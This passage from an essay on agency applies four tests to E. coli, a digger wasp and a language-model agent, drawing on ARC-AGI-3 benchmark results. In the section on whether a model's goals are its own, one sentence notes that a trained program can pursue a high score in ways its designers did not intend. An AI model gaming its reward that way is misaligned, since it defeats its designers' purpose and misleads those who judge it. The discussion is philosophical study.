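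DiFrisco and Gawne reply that biologists already have two kinds of explanation and don't need another. When a wound heals, signalling molecules control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells. This mechanism explains how the wound heals, and natural selection explains why animals have it. Saying that the wound healed because the animal is an agent with the goal of healing adds nothing to these explanations and doesn't help predict when healing will fail.

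DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that biologists can identify an organism's goals except through selection. Walsh and Fulda use roughly Nagel's criteria of persistence and plasticity, but by those criteria the goal of every animal is to die, since animals reach death from many starting points and by many paths. We also can't go by what looks good for the animal. Male antechinuses, small marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males kept away from females live longer. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that we can judge whether this behaviour is adaptive only by the number of offspring. They think we can identify goals unrelated to reproduction only in a creature that can report what it wants.

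Sultan, quoted in Quanta Magazine, replies that critics have misunderstood the proposal. She says that agency in her sense results from physical processes, involves no conscious desire or intention, and can be tested. This removes the suspicion of a mysterious life force, but it makes the other half of the critique harder to answer, because if agency results from ordinary mechanisms, its defenders have to show what the word adds to a description of those mechanisms.

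One reason to describe an organism as an agent is that the description picks out the right cause. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell says that you, not your atoms or your genes, made your coffee this morning. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) defend this against the view that the cause is always some part inside the organism. They point out that an organism replaces its matter while keeping its organisation, and that much of its activity starts from within. In brain-imaging studies, for example, a task typically changes activity in the relevant areas by only 1 or 2 per cent of the background level.

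DiFrisco and Gawne answer part of this well. The heat that tides produce inside a moon depends on what the moon is made of, so it has internal causes too, but nobody calls the moon an agent. They also argue that nobody can test whether the whole organism caused something, because every experiment on the whole also changes its parts. This objection is less convincing, because an experimenter can cut the links between parts while leaving each part working, for example by cutting the wire between the thermostat and the boiler. If the behaviour then disappears, it depended on how the parts were organised.

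Another answer is based on what animals do within their lifetimes. Evolution gave a hare its fear of foxes, but the hare has to choose in the moment whether to run left or right, and it had no goal of escaping this fox until the fox appeared. Animals can also start eating a new plant, which changes the selection that later generations face. DiFrisco accepts that such behaviour occurs, but regards "decision" as a convenient name for a complicated, context-sensitive mechanism.

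The critique works well against treating agency as an extra cause alongside mechanisms, but less well against using the word to classify systems. Human decisions also have mechanisms, and DiFrisco and Gawne still call humans agents, so having a mechanism can't disqualify a hare. We probably don't need reports to discover goals, either. The experiment with the mouse on the ice could distinguish a wish for cheese from a wish for warmth without any report from the mouse. The experimenter has to choose the variables, but the resulting predictions can still fail.

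### Agency by degrees

Many people on both sides of these disputes would prefer a scale to a sharp line. Kevin Mitchell warns that definitions tempt people to sort everything into agents and non-agents, and Potter and Mitchell list eight criteria that they treat as dimensions. A system should:

- keep itself physically distinct from its surroundings;
- persist;
- start some of its activity from within;
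- work as an integrated whole;
- have behaviour that its smallest parts don't completely fix;
- be able to produce the same behaviour through different arrangements of those parts;
- carry the effects of its history;
- have norms that apply to the system as a whole.

They consider each of these necessary for agency, which fits awkwardly with the idea of a scale. If a system must persist to be an agent, and persistence comes in degrees, someone still has to decide how much persistence is enough.

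DiFrisco and Gawne think it is a mistake to place agency on a scale. They point out that bird flight evolved gradually from wingless ancestors, yet it would be absurd to say that those ancestors could fly to a lesser degree. This comparison undermines the argument that bacteria must have a little agency because humans evolved from simpler organisms, but it doesn't rule out every scale. Some animals glide, and biologists can measure how far. To decide whether a bacterium is more like the wingless ancestor or the glider, we need to know what it can do, not just that agency evolved gradually.

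The numbers from Orseau's method measure how strongly the evidence favours describing a system as a device or as an agent, so they can't serve as a scale of this kind. A probability of 0.92 that the randomly moving triangle was a device doesn't mean that it was 8 per cent agent. More evidence of the same kind could move that probability towards 0 or 1 without any change in the triangle.

Potter suggests developing separate measures for different dimensions of agency. A convection roll lasts only while the liquid is heated, but the liquid starts moving without anyone pushing it. An unused thermostat lasts for years but does nothing. Measurements could describe both differences precisely, but ranking the two systems would still require someone to decide how much each dimension should count.

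## The tests applied to a bacterium, a digger wasp and a language-model agent

*E. coli*, a digger wasp and a language-model agent are disputed cases, and each passes some of the four tests more clearly than others. The boundaries of the two organisms are easy to draw, since the bacterium ends at its outer membrane and the wasp at the surface of her body. The language-model agent's boundary is harder to draw, and the result of one test depends on where the tester draws it.

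### A bacterium that runs and tumbles

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by turning several thin filaments, each with its own motor. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight *run* that lasts about a second. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the filaments separate and the cell *tumbles* on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, roughly random direction.

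The cell cannot aim at food, but it is less likely to tumble while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. Suppose a cell moves back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres per second, running for 1.2 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. One run each way takes it 24 micrometres forward and 20 back. It gains 4 micrometres in 2.4 seconds, including the time for two tumbles, which is a little less than its own length every second.

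Steering like this requires a comparison between the present concentration and that of a few seconds ago. When the chemical binds to receptors on the cell's surface, the receptors become less active, which makes tumbles rarer. The receptors then gain small chemical tags, called methyl groups, which bring their activity back to normal. When they are too active, they lose tags. A simplified version is

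a(t) = m(t) − c(t)

m(t+1) = m(t) + (1 − a(t)) ÷ 2,

where a is the receptors' activity, c the amount of the chemical and m the number of tags, all in convenient units. The normal activity is 1. If c is 2 and m is 3, the cell is at that level. If an experimenter raises c to 2.8 and keeps it there, the activity drops to 0.2 and then recovers to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and so on.

Real cells behave in much the same way. After someone mixes an attractant into the liquid, the cells swim without tumbling at first, but within seconds or minutes they tumble as often as before, although the attractant is still there. The bacterium therefore passes the first test.

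The resetting also makes steering possible. If c rises by 0.1 at every step, as it might when the cell swims towards food, the activity settles at 0.8 and tumbles remain rare until the rise stops. Without the tags, a cell in a rich liquid would hardly tumble, whatever its direction.

Biologists call this resetting adaptation, in the sensory sense only. It is regulation by error because it corrects deviations in the receptors' activity. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues pointed out that it works like the kind of engineer's controller with a memory that could hold a room at exactly 20 degrees.

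The tags are part of the cell's state, and its rule for tumbling stays the same as they change. They resemble the positions of the homeostat's switches, which did count as its policy, but those switches move only when the homeostat fails. The tags change whenever the concentration does, even while the cell is swimming straight towards food.

The result of the second test depends on which behaviour the tester examines. The bacterium steers using only information from the present and the last few seconds, so a longer run is at most a prediction that the concentration will keep rising. Its gene regulation is better evidence of prediction, because lactose activates the genes for digesting maltose before any maltose arrives.

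Philosophers disagree about whether such preparation is a form of thinking. Fred Adams holds that thought requires concepts, and he classifies what bacteria do as hardwired responses to what they sense. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims replies that a state can be about something without involving concepts, and proposes grading such states by how far into the future they are directed. A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute, because even a hardwired response can come before the disturbance.

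For the third test, the experimenter has to break the match between the attractant and food. The biochemist Julius Adler reported such a case in 1969, in which mutant bacteria that could not digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it. The mutants may have had too little time to learn, but biologists have not established that a single cell ever learns to ignore an attractant that doesn't feed it. On present evidence, the bacterium's steering fails the test. Its gene regulation may pass, because Kashiwagi and colleagues' engineered cells reached the state they needed without a dedicated signal, though the researchers had built that state into them.

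In the fourth test, the antibiotic ampicillin is a simple way to check that the bacterium makes its own boundary. The drug disrupts the building of the cell wall, so a growing cell bursts. The boundary lasts only as long as the cell keeps making it, and swimming helps the cell get the food it needs to do so.

The galactose mutants complicate the result, because their metabolism does not control their attraction to the sugar. But *E. coli* also has a receptor, Aer, that responds to changes in the cell's own energy production. Swimming that depends on this receptor fits the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues well. DiFrisco and Gawne would still object that calling it agency adds nothing to the mechanism, so the result remains disputed.

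### The wasp that keeps checking her nest

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and brings it home as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. In a famous story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. On one occasion the experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp repeated the check every time instead of pulling the cricket straight in.

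The engineer Dean Wooldridge told this story in 1963 and compared the wasp's behaviour to computer subroutines. Daniel Dennett began using the story in 1973, and Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the word to describe a worry about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported that one wasp repeated the routine forty times, and that the others he tested in the same colony were just as persistent. But in a second colony of the same species, the wasps stopped repeating it, some after only two or three trials. In a third place, they repeated it every time.

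The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment around 1900, as did Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann later. The results vary widely, both between species and within them:

| Observer | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | One wasp repeated the visit 40 times without a change |
| Fabre, second colony | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | Wasps dragged the cricket straight in, some after two or three trials |
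| The Peckhams | One American *Sphex* | Dragged the prey in after 4, 4 and 7 repeats on three different days |
| Baerends | *Ammophila campestris* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp changed its behaviour |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann | 31 wasps of an American *Sphex* species | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke off and took the prey in, 5 gave up searching, and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

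Wooldridge probably took the story from a book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which gives evidence against it in the same paragraph by mentioning the Peckhams' different result. Wooldridge left out that result and Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

The digger wasp's famous repetition clearly passes the first test. The experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and each time the wasp put it back at the burrow entrance.

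Baerends's study of *Ammophila*, a wasp that feeds caterpillars to its young over several days, provided evidence for the second test. The wasp looks after more than one nest at a time, and visits each without prey before bringing more. Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests and found that what the wasp met on the visit without prey affected how many she brought later that day and even the next day. If the essential variable is the larva's hunger, she acts in advance, because the larva has not yet run out of food, but if it is the number of caterpillars in the nest, she is correcting an error. The larva's hunger seems the more natural choice, since the caterpillars are there to keep the larva alive.

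The wasp's result on the third test is less clear. A wasp that finally drags the cricket straight in may have found a new policy, or she may have followed an inherited rule to skip the visit after several interruptions. The Peckhams' wasp needed seven repeats on the last day and only four on the earlier ones, which suggests that she had not learned anything lasting.

One of Teschner's wasps was nesting on a steep slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away while she turned round to pull it in. After six failures, she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it to a spot above the entrance and used her legs as a brake while she turned. This looks like a new solution to a problem her usual routine couldn't solve, although it is a single observation.

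The cricket experiment is a poor version of the third test because it doesn't make the old policy fail permanently. At the end of each full series, Brockmann left the prey where the wasp had put it, and the wasp always pulled it in. Going back inside can also be useful. Brockmann thought that prey could easily get stuck if a wasp pulled it in backwards, and Teschner found that some wasps use the visit to turn round. If prey rarely rolls away more than once or twice, repeating the visit does the wasp little harm.

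Judging a system from one disturbance can mislead. Fabre's first colony of wasps seemed rigid and his second flexible, so a naturalist who visited only one would have got a partial picture. A wasp can also be rigid about prey at the entrance but flexible about how many caterpillars to bring. The tester therefore needs to try several kinds of disturbance on several individuals. This is true even when a result is impressive, since the wasp on the slope doesn't show that other wasps can improvise.

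Keijzer suggests two reasons why the story has lasted. The first is that people on both sides of an old argument can use it. Fabre took it as a sign that insects lack real minds, while Wooldridge and Dennett took it as a sign that minds may be mechanisms. The second is that a wasp under an experimenter's complete control may stop seeming like an agent. Barrett and Johnson found in 2003 that moving shapes stopped looking alive to people who could start the display themselves. If something similar happens with the wasp, some of the story's force comes from the experimenter's position and not from anything about the wasp.

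In the fourth test, the wasp's boundary is clearly her own, because her body grows and repairs itself, and dies if those processes stop. Her goal is harder to assign, because the cricket feeds a larva and the wasp gets nothing from it. Like the salmon's journey, her work meets a norm of natural selection more easily than one of self-maintenance. Burge's account readily counts carrying a cricket home as agency, since it is coordinated behaviour by the whole animal. Most theorists who accept animal agency would count the wasp as an agent, but they would disagree about why.

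### A language model in games without instructions

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It becomes a language-model agent when other software, called a *harness*, carries out the actions it writes and sends back the results. Its parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so any change in its approach during a task must come from the record of what has happened so far.

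Some of the best evidence about whether it can do so comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 unfamiliar games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas the player had to work out earlier.

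ARC-AGI-3 doesn't include a proper version of the first test, because nothing in a game changes until the player acts. A tester could add one by moving a piece between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, provides some indirect evidence. In one version of the experiment, Astra could write and run code, and while playing a maze game it wrote a program to check its predictions against what it observed. A system that does this can notice a deviation and correct it, so it would probably pass the first test.

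The same maze contained guards and moving patrols, and Astra wrote another program to model the patrols. A player that plans its route around where a patrol will be acts before the disturbance, so it passes the second test. It also appears to meet Rosen's stricter definition. Because the model is code, a tester could read it, alter it and see whether the route changed to match.

The main results concern the third test. For each level, the testers compare the number of actions the system took with the number a typical successful person needed, and square the ratio:

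score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)².

A system that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25 per cent. The testers stop it once it has used about five times as many actions as a person, so even the slowest success scores about 4 per cent. In March 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent. Slow play alone can't explain a score that low, so the model must have failed to finish most levels.

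By September, Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models on equal terms. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. On the same harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent.

ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. Many of the others failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the official scores. Failing a game doesn't show that a person is not an agent, so failing this version of the third test may only mean that the environment was too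 difficult.

An OpenAI experiment suggests that the adaptation depends partly on what the harness preserves. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them. These changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra, which reached 99.9 per cent when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves.

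The parameters were the same in both of OpenAI's conditions, so the improvement came from the record the system could carry forward. A tester who counts only the parameters as part of the system has to say that nothing in it adapted, but if the record is included, the system has a part that can change its policy.

In one game, some notes in Astra's record listed the player's position and the direction it faced, which change from turn to turn, like the bacterium's tags. Other notes described what each control did. Notes of this second kind can stay the same as long as they work and change when they fail, so they count as policy. The system with its record therefore passes the third test, provided that the games were new to it.

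That condition is difficult to check. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train a model on huge numbers of artificial games that resemble the test. As an example, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the colour code of an earlier benchmark in the series without being told it. Some of the progress since March may come from practice on similar games. But the private games have different mechanics from the public ones, and random play almost never solves a level beyond the first. Practice may teach a system how to explore, but the system still has to discover each private game's rules by playing.

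A harness can also contain too much of the solution. A team at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The first result may be due more to strategies people built into the harness than to anything the model discovered. The standard harness mostly avoids this problem, so its lower scores are better evidence of adaptation.

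Passing is also weaker evidence than it would be in a richer environment. ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### Are the language model's goals its own?

*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests. But the standard instructions give the system the goal of winning, and the designers have already decided what counts as winning in each game. The system has to discover a goal rather than supply one, so its scores provide very little evidence about the fourth test.

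In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the three conditions of the 2009 definition to large language models and argued that the models fail this test. A language model doesn't produce itself through its own activity, so it lacks individuality. It doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it is at best partly the source of its interactions, which usually begin when a person writes to it. They concluded that a system such as ChatGPT is a kind of automaton that takes part in conversation without autonomous agency.

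Like the robot left in a cupboard, a language model that nobody runs for a year keeps the same parameters. Adding a harness and a record doesn't change this, because neither deteriorates when the system fails at its task.

One reply is that ARC Prize's human testers, like the courier, pursued a goal that someone else had set. ARC Prize paid them at least $115 a session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and nobody doubts that they were acting. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the testers wanted the money for their own purposes. A few testers visibly showed that their goals differed from the experimenters' by abandoning the harder games to try more of the easy ones, and ARC Prize excluded their sessions.

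A trained program can also pursue a high score in a way its designers did not intend, so this difference is not decisive. A stronger defence of machine agency would challenge the definition's requirement that an agent be precarious, using the example of the person who could act without ever needing food or repair. This reply weakens the case that language models cannot be agents, but it doesn't establish that any of them has a goal of its own. The defender would still have to explain what makes a goal belong to a system that doesn't depend on achieving it.

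Something has *moral status* if we owe it consideration for its own sake. Some philosophers think agency bears on moral status, because a being with goals of its own can have them frustrated, and this may be bad for it even if it feels nothing. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, treats robust agency as a possible basis for moral status, separate from consciousness. None of the four tests measures consciousness, so passing them does not show whether a system feels anything.

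### The verdicts

| Test | *E. coli* | Digger wasp | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to an end state | Passes: its tumbling rate recovers after a rise in attractant | Passes: she puts displaced prey back at the entrance | Probably passes: Astra checked its predictions against the game, but nobody displaced anything |
| Acts before a disturbance | Passes: lactose activates its genes for maltose | Passes if the variable is the larva's hunger: an earlier visit affects how much food she brings | Passes: Astra modelled moving patrols |
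| Finds a new way of acting | Steering fails: mutants swim towards sugar they cannot digest. Gene activity: disputed | Disputed: some wasps drop the visit and others repeat it, and one solved a problem on a slope | Passes with its record, if the games were new to it; the fixed parameters alone fail |
| Has its own boundary and goal | Boundary passes: a growing cell bursts if it cannot build its wall. Goal: disputed | Boundary passes: her body maintains itself. Goal: disputed, because the prey feeds her young | Boundary fails: the parameters last without any activity. Goal: disputed |
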